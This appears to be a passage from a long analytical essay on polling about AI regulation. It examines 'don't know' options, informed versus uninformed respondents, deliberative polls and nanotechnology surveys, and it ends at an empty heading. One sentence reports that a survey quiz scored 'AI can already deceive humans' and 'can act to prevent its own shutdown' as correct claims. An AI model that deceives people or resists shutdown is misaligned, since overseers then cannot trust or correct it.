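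Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested this view in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 4,810 American adults through the online panel Prolific between September and December 2022. Respondents said whether they supported or opposed a policy on each of eight subjects: abortion, border security, capital gains tax, the estate tax, infrastructure, the minimum wage, transgender military service and vaccine mandates. A random half also saw "don't know" below the other two answers. Both groups could skip any question. After each opinion, respondents rated how sure they were of it, and at the end they took a five-question quiz on politics.

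Respondents who weren't offered a "don't know" option skipped a question 10 times out of 19,240, or 0.05 percent of the time. Those who were offered it chose it or skipped 15 percent of the time. That share was about 6 to 13 percent on most questions, but 20 percent on capital gains tax and 38.5 percent on the estate tax. Letting people skip questions is therefore no substitute for offering "don't know", at least in online polls.

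The "don't know" option lowered average support for the policies from 67.3 to 58.8 percent of all respondents, and support lost its majority on three of the eight subjects. But the option drew people from both sides. Among those who gave an opinion, the balance moved by an average of 1 point, which chance could easily explain. The largest shift, 3 points on vaccine mandates, was the only one to reach statistical significance. With eight tests, there is about a one in three chance of at least one such result even if the option never changes the balance. So far, these results support the earlier view.

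Offering "don't know" changed the balance of opinion among the 18 percent of respondents who got no more than one quiz question right. The shift was 10 points on the estate tax, 7.2 on abortion and 5.6 on infrastructure. This group split almost evenly over keeping the estate tax when the option was missing, but only 39 percent of those with an opinion wanted to keep the tax when it was offered. The views of well-informed people on these subjects hardly changed. Three significant results out of eight are hard to attribute to chance, although the balance in the low-information group did not shift in the expected direction on three other subjects.

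Offering a "don't know" option therefore also changed the gaps between more and less informed people, by more than 5 points on four subjects. On infrastructure and abortion, the less informed seemed less supportive than the well informed when everyone had to choose, but more supportive when people could say "don't know". A pollster comparing groups that differ in political knowledge, such as graduates and non-graduates, could report a difference that comes partly from the answer format.

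Respondents who were offered a "don't know" option were also more certain of the opinions they gave, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien take this as evidence that the option removes people who would otherwise guess. The same difference would appear if it removed people with weak but genuine preferences, so the result supports their explanation but does not prove it.

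They also estimate that about 37 percent of people who would have chosen "don't know" but were not offered it answered at random, while the rest had a preference. The share answering at random was 73 percent among the least informed and 4 percent among the best informed. These estimates assume that people who choose "don't know" to save effort have the same preferences as people who answer. If the estimates are right, only about 5 or 6 percent of all answers in the group without the option were random (37 percent of the 15 percent who would have chosen "don't know"). When that many people split evenly instead of about two to one, the total moves by only about 1 point, which is why the overall balance barely changed.

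### "Not sure" in AI polls

The experiment did not include AI, but in YouGov's spring 2026 poll, the share of people answering "not sure" varied just as widely across questions about AI. Of the 1,099 respondents, 7 percent were not sure how much AI will affect society, and 46 percent were not sure whether humans could tell if an AI system were conscious. On regulation in general, 11 percent were not sure, about the same as on the familiar subjects in the experiment. On whether the federal government should block state AI laws, 30 percent were not sure, between the figures for the two tax questions. YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025), a one-question poll of 14,928 adults in November 2025, also found 30 percent.

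Respondents can also avoid taking a side without choosing "don't know". Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) used a scale running between two positions, and 29 percent took neither side. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that a September 2026 Data for Progress poll found 68 percent support and 25 percent opposition for a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently prohibit superintelligence.

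| Poll | Subject | How respondents could avoid taking a side | Share who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, June 2025 | National AI policy or 50 state policies | No option | 0% |
| Data for Progress, Sept 2026 | Bill to pause advanced AI | Share left over | 7% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keeping safety rules or faster development | Unsure | 11% |
| Verasight, July–Aug 2025 | Temporary pause | "Not sure" | 17% |
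| Institute for Family Studies, Nov 2025 | Blocking state laws through a military bill | "Not sure" | 24% |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Ten-year block on state laws | "Not sure" | 27% |
| Verasight, Jan 2024 | Slowing AI down or speeding it up | Middle of a scale | 29% |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | AI's effect on society | "Neither" and "not sure" | 17% and 8% |

A neutral midpoint and "not sure" are different answers. Someone who expects AI's good and bad effects to cancel out has made a judgement, unlike someone who has no idea. A poll that offers only one of these answers groups both kinds of people together. Smith describes a 1956 American election survey that separated them. On average, 60 percent of the people who took no side on an issue said they had no opinion, and 34 percent said they were not sure or that it depended. In a later survey on wind energy, interviewers judged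 that 45 percent of the "don't know" answers came from people who were torn. So many of the 17 percent in Verasight's pause poll may have understood the proposal and seen reasons on both sides.

People also use "don't know" to avoid giving socially unacceptable answers on subjects such as racial integration, according to work by the political scientist Adam Berinsky that Elkjær and Wlezien cite. Opposing safety rules for AI carries much less stigma, so this probably matters little in AI polls.

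### Who chooses it

YouGov published the "not sure" share for several groups. The table gives it, in percent, for the three questions closest to the subject.

| Group | AI's effect on society | More or less regulation | Federal block on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6 | 8 | 23 |
| Women | 9 | 13 | 37 |
| Aged 18–29 | 4 | 10 | 33 |
| Aged 30–44 | 8 | 13 | 33 |
| Aged 45–64 | 8 | 11 | 26 |
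| Aged 65 and over | 10 | 9 | 29 |
| No college degree | 9 | 12 | 34 |
| College degree | 5 | 8 | 23 |

Women and people without a degree chose "not sure" more often on all three questions. On state laws, the gaps were 14 points by gender and 11 points by education, which are too large to be chance. Age had no consistent effect. The youngest adults were the least likely to be unsure about society and among the most likely to be unsure about state laws, but most age groups had only about 300 people, so gaps of 6 or 7 points could be noise. In the Institute for Family Studies' November poll, however, younger voters were less likely to be unsure about blocking state laws, at 17 percent of those under 35 compared with 24 percent of all voters.

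YouGov did not break these answers down by AI use, but its figures on use give some indirect evidence. A third of people without a degree said they never use AI tools, compared with 13 percent of graduates, so inexperience could explain the gap by education. It can't easily explain the gap by sex, because about a quarter of both men and women never use AI. People over 65 are the least likely to use it, with 37 percent saying they never do, yet they were no more unsure about state laws than the youngest adults.

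When one group chooses "not sure" more often than another, it can change which group appears more opposed to a policy, and by how much. Forty-one percent of men and 38 percent of women opposed a federal block on state laws, but among those who took a side, 53 percent of men and 60 percent of women were opposed. Both differences could be due to chance, but a headline about the "gender gap" could point in either direction depending on how its writer treated the undecided. In the Institute for Family Studies poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 43 percent of Donald Trump's were opposed. That 27-point gap narrows to 20 points after removing the unsure, who made up 16 percent of Harris voters and 32 percent of Trump voters.

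### Working with 57/19/24

The Institute for Family Studies reported 57 percent opposed to the military-bill provision, 19 percent in favour and 24 percent unsure. Its "3-to-1" margin is the ratio of 57 to 19, which effectively drops the unsure. Other treatments give other results:

| Treatment of the 24% unsure | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 75% | 25% |
| Divide them evenly | 69% | 31% |
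| 37% answer at random, the rest like people with a view | 73% | 27% |
| Count all of them as supporters | 57% | 43% |
| Count all of them as opponents | 81% | 19% |

Among the people polled, opposition must lie between 57 and 81 percent, whatever the unsure would have said if pressed. The third treatment uses Elkjær and Wlezien's estimate of guessing and falls between the first two, so a forced choice on this wording would probably have produced roughly 70 to 75 percent opposition. That estimate assumes that the unsure either guess or resemble everyone else. If they infer an answer from the question, they could lean heavily one way. The poll had 1,000 respondents (Institute for Family Studies, *The Artificial Politics of AI*, 2026), so sampling error adds about 3 points at each end of the 57 to 81 percent range.

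The bounds apply only to that question. YouGov's spring poll on the same policy gives bounds of about 40 and 70 percent. Among respondents who gave an opinion, opposition is 56 percent in YouGov's poll and 75 percent in the institute's. That is still a 19-point difference, so the "not sure" option can't explain the gap between the two polls.

The calculation also works in the opposite direction. TechNet's forced choice between one national policy and fifty state ones split 71/29. If 24 percent had no view, as in the institute's poll, and the rest divided in the same way, multiplying each share by 0.76 would give 54/22, which is still a majority but a much smaller one. The majority would disappear if slightly under 30 percent had no view, which is about the share YouGov found on blocking state laws.

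This conversion assumes that people without a view split 71 to 29 like everyone else. If they had instead guessed at random, 12 points on each side would be guesses, and the result would be 59/17/24. If they had all chosen the national policy, it would be 47/29/24. The last case is extreme, though TechNet's preceding item had given them a reason to choose that side.

### Whether precautionary questions draw in the undecided

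Someone who knows little about AI may feel unable to make the forecast that a net-benefit question requires, but can answer a precautionary question with a general rule, such as testing things before selling them. If so, fewer people should say "not sure" to precautionary questions than to net-benefit ones, and most of the extra answers should be cautious. This would repeat the Monetary Control Act effect, with respondents inferring the question's meaning from the word "safe".

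*Effects of Presenting One versus Two Sides of an Issue*, a split-sample experiment in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, found that adding an opposing position to a question affected whether respondents gave an opinion, even after a filter had removed people who said they had none. It found no evidence that less educated respondents were more affected.

In Chung and colleagues' experiment on the European privacy law, a neutral description raised support by 24 points. At most 9 percent of people who had read nothing about the law opposed it, so at least 15 of those points must have come from people who would otherwise have had no opinion. Precautionary questions often contain a similar short explanation, because they mention the danger that the policy is meant to prevent.

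AI polls show little sign of the effect. In YouGov's 2023 experiment on a six-month pause, about 20 percent took no side whether or not the question mentioned the risks, though the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a 6-point difference. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, more people were unsure about regulation (11 percent) than about AI's effect on society (8 percent), but the question on society also offered "neither". The share left over in the Ipsos question on benefits and drawbacks was 17 percent, the same as the "not sure" share in Verasight's question on a pause.

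The Data for Progress result also suggests that undecided people do not simply join the cautious side. Its poll found 68 percent support for a pause, almost the same as Verasight's 67 percent, but opposition was 9 points higher and the share without a side was 10 points lower. If those 10 points had split the way Verasight's other respondents did, support would have been about 75 percent. However, Data for Progress polled likely voters, more than a year later, about a specific bill that included a permanent ban, and any of these differences could have raised opposition.

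Even a strong effect from a "don't know" option could not explain the whole contrast between precautionary and net-benefit results. In the Ipsos survey, 41 percent saw more drawbacks than benefits and 17 percent took no side. If everyone in both groups had wanted a pause, support would have reached 58 percent, 9 points below the 67 percent Verasight found. Unless the two samples differed a good deal, some of the people who saw more benefits must also have wanted a pause.

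A survey that randomly assigned 1,600 people to each kind of question, and offered "not sure" in both, could detect a difference of about 3.5 percentage points in the share who choose it. Comparing the share of cautious answers with and without that option would then show whether people who would choose "not sure" tend to give cautious answers when they can't.

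## What informed respondents say

Offering a "don't know" option removes people who have no view of AI. Another approach is to ask what people think once they know something about it, but researchers have reported opposite results. Bryson Gillette, which ran the Future of Life Institute survey, concluded that the more adults know about AI's abilities, the more they favour strong regulation. Palm and colleagues cite studies from Germany and the United States in which people who knew more about AI saw smaller risks or were more willing to support its use.

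Some of this disagreement comes from different uses of the word "informed". Researchers apply it to people who already know about AI or use it, people who read a briefing during the survey, and people who spend days discussing AI with each other and with experts.

### People who already know or use more

The Annenberg Public Policy Center broke down its 2026 results by how often people had used AI in the past month. The table shows percentages from its June–July survey.

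| Use of AI in the past month | AI's impact on the US will be positive | It will be negative | Government has done too little to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 | 54 | 71 |
| Once to a few times | 14 | 40 | 70 |
| Many times or almost every day | 29 | 29 | 63 |

Heavy users were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect a negative impact, but only 8 points less likely to say the government had done too little. With 253 non-users in the sample, the margin of error on such a difference is about 10 points, so the gap on regulation could be chance. The spring survey showed a similar pattern, with gaps of 12 and 7 points respectively. Using AI is associated with a more positive answer to a net-benefit question, but has little association with wanting more rules. Heavy users were also about as likely as non-users to expect AI to harm privacy and data security (69 percent against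 68 percent).

In YouGov's April 2023 wording experiment, people who often used AI tools were at least as likely as other Americans to support a six-month pause. They were also more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure. Sixty-three percent of frequent users were concerned that AI could end the human race, compared with 37 percent of people who never used the tools. Age probably explains part of that gap, since adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to have this concern and were also more worried about extinction in general.

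### Self-rated and tested knowledge

Bryson Gillette asked respondents how much they knew about AI, as surveys usually do, but also tested them. Respondents judged whether AI could already do various things, such as recommend films, feel genuine emotions or deceive humans, and the pollsters counted the correct answers out of 16. Twenty-four percent of the sample scored high (12 or more), 61 percent moderate and 15 percent low (7 or fewer).

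Test scores hardly matched self-ratings. Among high scorers, 45 percent said they had only a basic understanding and 35 percent a working knowledge, so at most a fifth rated their knowledge as advanced or expert. People who rated themselves advanced or expert were among the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 46 percent, and so were people with low test scores, at 39 percent. Informed respondents can therefore appear to want less regulation when a poll uses self-ratings and more when it uses a test.

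High scorers took the risks much more seriously. Seventy-nine percent of them called the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of low scorers. They also gave slightly more weight to the benefits, although most of those gaps were smaller. But some of this result comes from the test itself, because two of its correct answers were that AI can already deceive humans and can already act to prevent its own shutdown. Respondents who believed these claims had a reason to fear AI and also earned points for their answers. A test of neutral facts about how the systems work might have found a weaker link between knowledge and concern.

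Bryson Gillette ranked approaches to advanced AI by how much each group supported them, and a pause ranked lower among better-informed respondents. An "immediate pause until safety is proven" came second among low scorers, people who said they had no knowledge of AI, and those who had never used it or had tried it once or twice. It was not in the top three for high scorers, self-described experts or regular users, who preferred heavy regulation or rules like those for medicines. High scorers could still have supported a pause in large numbers, but the rankings suggest that a pause appeals more, relative to testing and licensing, to the people who know least.

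### Why the correlation may mislead

None of these comparisons shows how opinion would change if everyone learned more about AI. People who like AI use it more and read more about it, so their attitudes may have led to their knowledge. The Annenberg surveys, in which mostly the same people took part twice, may show a trace of this. Between spring and summer, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent. Non-users became more negative about AI and heavy users more positive, while overall opinion barely moved. One would expect this if some disenchanted users had stopped using AI, but the changes within each group are small enough to be chance.

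According to Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), 68 percent of American adults called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI in June 2026, up from 60 percent a year earlier. Over the same year, Americans became less hopeful about AI's effect on the economy, productivity and jobs, and their trust in it stayed low. This is not what we would expect if knowledge made people more optimistic, though other events that year may have outweighed any effect of learning. To isolate that effect, researchers have to give information to some people at random and withhold it from others, as several have done with nanotechnology.

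### A briefing inside the survey

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs all its survey respondents. In the summer of 2025, 1,202 American adults took its 20-minute online survey on AI policy, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*. They first read about the technology's promise, including new medicines and several trillion dollars of economic growth. They then read about biased decisions, fake videos and stolen data, and about some experts' fear that AI could escape human control, which other experts think is exaggerated. Finally, they read that a government can either act after a product has done harm or take a "preventative approach", as it does when it requires tests of new drugs.

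The first proposal was precautionary and limited to new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. The government or an independent body would have to test each program, and any that failed would not go into general use. Respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides, before saying whether they favoured it.

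| Proposal | Found each argument for it convincing | Found each argument against it convincing | In favour | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | 77–84% | 59–69% | 79% | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Audits of AI already in use | None given | None given | 78% | 82% | 78% | 65% |
| Telling the government how AI was trained | 78–80% | 59–66% | 74% | 77% | 76% | 61% |
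| Labels on deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) | 83–84% | 53–57% | 80% | 83% | 81% | 65% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 82% | 53–56% | 80% | 83% | 78% | 75% |
| Treaty against weapons that choose to fire by themselves | 74–81% | 60–64% | 74% | 75% | 77% | 63% |

Most people found every argument on both sides convincing. They may have seen some merit in each or simply been agreeable. The two sides differed more in how many people found their arguments "very convincing". Between 33 and 47 percent said this of the arguments in favour of testing, and between 19 and 25 percent said it of the arguments against.

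The most persuasive argument against testing, which 69 percent found convincing, was that federal officials would build their own political bias into the tests. Sixty percent were convinced by the argument that caution would slow innovation and forfeit some of AI's benefits. Opponents of testing might therefore do better by criticising the officials who would run the tests than by warning about delay. But at least 48 percent of the sample must have found the argument about biased officials convincing and still favoured the tests. Republicans found all five opposing arguments more convincing than Democrats did, yet they supported the tests at least as strongly.

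Independents supported the tests least and also reported being the least informed. Forty-six percent said they had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, compared with 27 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats. Support also rose with education, from 75 percent of people with no more than a high school education to 93 percent of those with a postgraduate degree. Both patterns count against the idea that informed people want less precaution, at least when precaution means testing.

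The study can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind, because the pollsters asked for respondents' views only after presenting them. The audit proposal came without arguments and got almost the same support, but it isn't a reliable comparison because respondents had already read ten arguments about testing, most of which also apply to audits.

A rough comparison with another poll suggests that the briefing did little to reduce support. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 71 percent of likely voters supported a bill requiring safety tests before release and 13 percent opposed it, after one short argument from each side. Excluding those who were not sure, 85 percent were in favour, compared with 79 percent in the Maryland study, which had no "not sure" option. The polls covered different populations and policies, and either difference could account for the 6-point gap. If the five opposing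 arguments had greatly reduced support for testing, the gap would be much larger.

### Weekends of deliberation

Deliberative polling involves much more than reading. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses the method's results to judge how chatbots influence their users, describes the procedure that the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford. Organisers survey a representative sample and give it balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again.

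Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several deliberative polls on AI. The largest with published figures took place online over a weekend in October 2023. Meta commissioned it to find out how people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States wanted chatbots to behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 1,545 participants before and after the weekend.

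| Country | "AI has a positive impact", before | After | Had used a chatbot, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

The positive share rose among participants in all four countries, by 4 to 9 points. These figures don't account for changes in the control group, 1,108 people who had also said they were interested in taking part and who answered both surveys without deliberating. Any change in that group should be subtracted before the rest is attributed to the discussion. According to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which analysed transcripts from Stanford's forums, the control group received no briefing material either. Even after the subtraction, the result would therefore combine the effects of reading, talking,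 hearing experts and trying a chatbot, which many participants seem to have done for the first time between the two surveys.

Participants grew fonder of AI, but in Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 points. This is easy to miss in a poll with only a net-benefit question, because a person can learn about a fault and still come to think better of the technology as a whole.

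A rise of about 5 points in the United States is also small compared with the gap between users and non-users. In Annenberg's summer survey, heavy users were 20 points more likely than non-users to expect AI to have a positive impact. The questions and years differ, but if a weekend of intensive learning moves opinion by 5 points, most of that gap probably comes from the kind of people who choose to use AI.

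Another experiment found a change in the same direction. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) ran a deliberative poll with a control group on three uses of AI by public authorities: deciding where to settle refugees, how to place welfare recipients in work, and whether to grant parole. After learning about these uses, participants were more supportive of AI in such decisions overall.

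In November 2025, Stanford ran a forum with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and three other companies in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became open to those uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. The lab's account gives no percentages, so the size of the shift is unclear. The finding resembles AIPI's result, in which most voters preferred guardrails to a ban.

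We can learn about participants' views on net benefit and safeguards from these events, but hardly anything about their views on holding AI back. Meta's agenda consisted of 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat their users, and the 2025 forum was about how companies should deploy agents. If participants had spent a weekend weighing the case for a moratorium, they might have become more or less supportive of one.

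Deliberative polls are also small. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI that makes decisions about consumers. The state has since replaced that law with one that KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) describes as weaker. The control groups had 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. If the lab compared only final answers, it could not distinguish gaps of less than about 9 points nationally, or 18 points in Colorado, from chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after would be more sensitive, but a typical shift of 5 points would still be hard to detect.

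### Discussion with AI agents

Bringing people together for a weekend is expensive, and AI might lower the cost. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which an AI agent interviews a person and then represents them in a discussion with other agents. The 746 American participants divided a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI safety. The options on privacy, for example, included limiting government surveillance and requiring consent before anyone uses personal data. Each participant tried three methods in random order: personally joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to represent them, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone.

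People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 points when an agent stood in for them. A 15-point change is like moving 15 percent of the money from one priority to another. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant but small, so most of the change did not depend on being in the discussion. Some of the change may have been noise, because few people would divide a budget the same way twice, and nobody repeated the task with nothing in between.

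The experiment can't show whether informed people want more precaution or less, because every priority offered was a safety priority and the reported changes show how much views moved but not in which direction. Participants also talked to AI agents rather than to one another. On average, they rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for being represented and 6.1 for the single system.

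Anthis and colleagues chose budgets because, in an earlier trial, simulated people asked to write policy statements in ordinary language agreed at the earliest opportunity every time. They disagreed only when more money for one aim meant less for another. Human majorities for "careful" development may also be partly due to questions that don't require such a trade-off.

Simulated participants can't yet entirely replace real ones. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes agents built from the survey records of participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed.

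### Who writes the briefing

With all these methods, whoever writes the briefing can steer the result. Short one-sided texts shift what people believe about their subject, and TechNet's position gained support during its own poll. A balanced briefing reduces this problem, but the choice of what to include still matters.

The Maryland study gave each side the same number of arguments, but the comparison with drug testing appeared in the neutral introduction, so opponents had to spend part of their first reply disputing it. Supporters had case histories, such as that of a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, while opponents had no example of a useful system that testing had delayed or kept off the market. The arguments against testing also left out China, although support for limits on AI fell sharply after a warning about China in the New Majority poll. A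 version with that warning would probably have found less than 79 percent support, though it's hard to guess how much less.

One remedy for slanted wording is to let an opponent help run the poll. In September 2024, the AI Policy Institute polled 1,018 likely California voters on Senate Bill 1047 together with an economist who opposed it. The bill would have required safety tests of advanced AI and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that supporters outnumbered opponents by 2.5 to one. When the institute had polled Californians about the bill on its own, 65 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it, a ratio of 2.6 to one. The advocate's wording evidently did little to inflate the majority in this case. The joint poll is good evidence because critics can't attribute its result to an advocate having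 written the questions alone.

### Whom a briefed sample represents

A second problem is that people who have read even a perfectly fair briefing no longer resemble the public, which hasn't read it. Defenders of deliberative polling accept this. According to *DeliberationBench*, the aim is to find out what a representative group would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. The results are useful to a legislator who wants to know whether support for a rule survives the best arguments against it, but they are a poor guide to how people will vote, because voters will hear campaign advertisements instead of vetted arguments.

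The group also may not be representative to begin with. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people for Meta's forum, of whom 5,476 were interested and 1,545 took part. Weighting corrects for age, sex and education, but not for curiosity about AI. About 60 percent of the American participants had already used a chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the forum probably attracted people unusually interested in the technology.

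Using AI to run the discussion may make this worse. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports an experiment on a representative sample in which people became less willing to take part when they learned that AI would be involved, and the effect depended on their attitudes to AI. If that carries over to forums about AI itself, the people who dislike AI most will be underrepresented in discussions meant to weigh their objections. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes the platform for its 2025 forum as AI-assisted.

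*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) examines whether automated discussion could spread the benefits of deliberation from small panels to the wider society. Panels currently reach few people. If the tenth of Americans willing to attend one all did so, and the share of them with a positive view of AI rose by 4.6 points, as it did among participants in 2023, the national share would rise by less than half a point.

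## Wording and information in nanotechnology surveys

Nanotechnology involves making materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, where familiar substances can behave in new ways. It is a useful comparison for AI because pollsters repeatedly asked Americans to weigh its benefits against its risks when about half had no opinion.

### Before and after a description

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a joint venture of the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars and the Pew Charitable Trusts, commissioned a telephone poll of about 1,000 American adults each year from 2006 to 2009. In the first three polls, Hart Research first asked a net-benefit question without explaining nanotechnology. Interviewers then read out a definition and a paragraph each on possible benefits (stain-resistant clothing, faster computers, new treatments for disease) and possible risks (harm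 from inhaled particles, damage to the environment, invisible monitoring devices), and asked the question again.

The table's percentages for 2006 and 2007 come from Peter D. Hart Research Associates' *Awareness Of And Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology And Federal Regulatory Agencies* (2007), and those for 2008 come from the firm's *Awareness Of And Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology And Synthetic Biology* (2008).

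| Poll | Description | Benefits outweigh risks | Risks outweigh benefits | About equal | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | Before | 15 | 7 | 35 | 43 |
| | After | 26 | 18 | 49 | 7 |
| August 2007 | Before | 18 | 6 | 25 | 51 |
| | After | 30 | 22 | 37 | 11 |
| August 2008 | Before | 20 | 7 | 25 | 48 |
| | After | 30 | 23 | 38 | 9 |

The description cut the "not sure" share from about half to about a tenth, and the newly formed opinions leaned less towards benefits than the earlier ones had. The change was greatest among people who had never heard of nanotechnology, who made up 42 percent of the 2007 sample. Before the description, 3 percent of them expected the benefits to outweigh the risks and 4 percent expected the reverse. Afterwards, 17 percent expected the benefits to outweigh the risks and 31 percent expected the reverse.

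The original press release for the 2006 poll, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Public Awareness of Nano Grows*, says that 35 percent expected the risks to outweigh the benefits and 7 percent expected them to be about equal. Hart had swapped these two figures, according to a footnote on the last page of the 2007 report. With the error, people who expected more risk than benefit appear to outnumber those who expected more benefit by more than two to one. In the corrected figures, those who expected more benefit are ahead by two to one. The uncorrected release is still online, so anyone citing the poll should check which version they have.

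Hart's results were typical of the period. In 2009, Terre Satterfield and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan. People who saw more benefits than risks outnumbered those who saw more risks by three to one, and 44 percent had no opinion. Harthorn (2018), one of the co-authors, later described these views as focused on benefits but potentially open to change.

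### The same text in a randomised experiment

People in Hart's polls were more worried about nanotechnology after learning about it, but the polls had no control group, and people who answer the same question twice may change their answer to seem open to what they have just heard. In December 2006, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues ran a controlled test with about 1,850 American adults from an online panel, reported in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*. Everyone read a short definition. About 350 people also read Hart's two paragraphs, in random order, and the other 1,500 did not. All of them then chose one of four answers, from the risks greatly outweighing the benefits to the benefits greatly outweighing the risks.

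Among people who had read only the definition, 53 percent thought the benefits outweighed the risks and 36 percent thought the reverse. Among those who had also read the paragraphs, the split was 57 to 38. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks), were 2.66 and 2.65, so the paragraphs made no difference overall.

This fits Hart's results better than it seems. Among people who took a side, 60 percent in each of Kahan's groups favoured benefits. In Hart's polls, that share was 68 to 75 percent before the description and 57 to 59 percent after it. Hart's first question mainly recorded people who already had a view, and the second added people who had been unsure. Kahan's survey included most of those people from the start. The apparent shift towards risk in Hart's polls therefore probably came more from a change in who took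 a side than from what people learned.

In August 2006, Hart found that 7 percent of Americans expected nanotechnology's risks to outweigh its benefits. Four months later, Kahan and colleagues found 36 percent. They think their definition of nanotechnology explains why only 11 percent of the people who read nothing else gave no answer, compared with nearly half in Hart's polls. The answer options probably mattered as much. Hart's question allowed for "about equal" and "not sure", while Kahan's had neither and told people to skip any question they were unsure about, which online respondents rarely do, as Elkjær and Wlezien found in their "don't know" experiment.

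### Why balanced information divided people

Although the average did not change, groups of respondents shifted in opposite directions. Kahan and colleagues had measured respondents' values on two scales. One ran from hierarchy, a preference for fixed social ranks and roles, to egalitarianism. The other ran from individualism, a preference for leaving people to provide for themselves, to communitarianism. Earlier research had found that hierarchical and individualistic people tend to dismiss warnings about environmental dangers, while egalitarian and communitarian people tend to believe them. The table gives average answers on the four-point scale, where higher numbers mean a more favourable view.

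| Group | Definition only | Definition and paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| White respondents | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Black respondents | 2.32 | 2.02 |

Egalitarian communitarians were 0.08 more positive than hierarchical individualists with only the definition, but 0.24 less positive with the paragraphs. This swing of 0.32 is 11 percent of the scale's length, about twice the gap that Bingaman and colleagues found between a hopeful and a frightening sentence about AI. The order of liberals and conservatives also reversed.

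Kahan and colleagues argue that people consider both whether a technology is dangerous and what taking a side on it would express about how society should be run. The definition alone gave them little to go on, but the paragraphs mentioned consumer goods and national security, then pollution and surveillance, which apparently let each group recognise the position that suited its values. The team's second experiment supports this account. According to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Publications*, people tended to agree with the expert whose values were closest to their own, whatever position that expert took.

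However, people can disagree about the same facts without defending an identity. Someone who expects companies to fix problems and someone who expects them to hide problems will reasonably draw different conclusions from news that a material might be harmful. The first experiment can't separate this explanation from Kahan's, because values and trust in business tend to go together.

The evidence of division is also weaker than the total sample size suggests. Splitting 350 readers among four combinations of values leaves fewer than 90 in each. Even with one-sided tests, which make it easier for a predicted effect to count as significant, the gap between Republicans and Democrats did not widen significantly (p = 0.11). The paper describes this as an 89 percent likelihood that the effect was real, but a p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, so it doesn't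 give the probability that the effect exists.

The experiment is more convincing as a test of the "familiarity hypothesis", that support for nanotechnology would grow as people learned about it. People who said they had heard a lot were much more positive than others. In Kahan's first group, 83 percent of them favoured benefits, compared with 47 percent of people who had heard little or nothing. But reading the paragraphs did not make the poorly informed more positive or significantly narrow the gap. The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), found no support for the hypothesis. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* says that commentators had confused cause and effect, because people who already liked technology were more likely to learn about nanotechnology.

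### One-sided descriptions and separate questions

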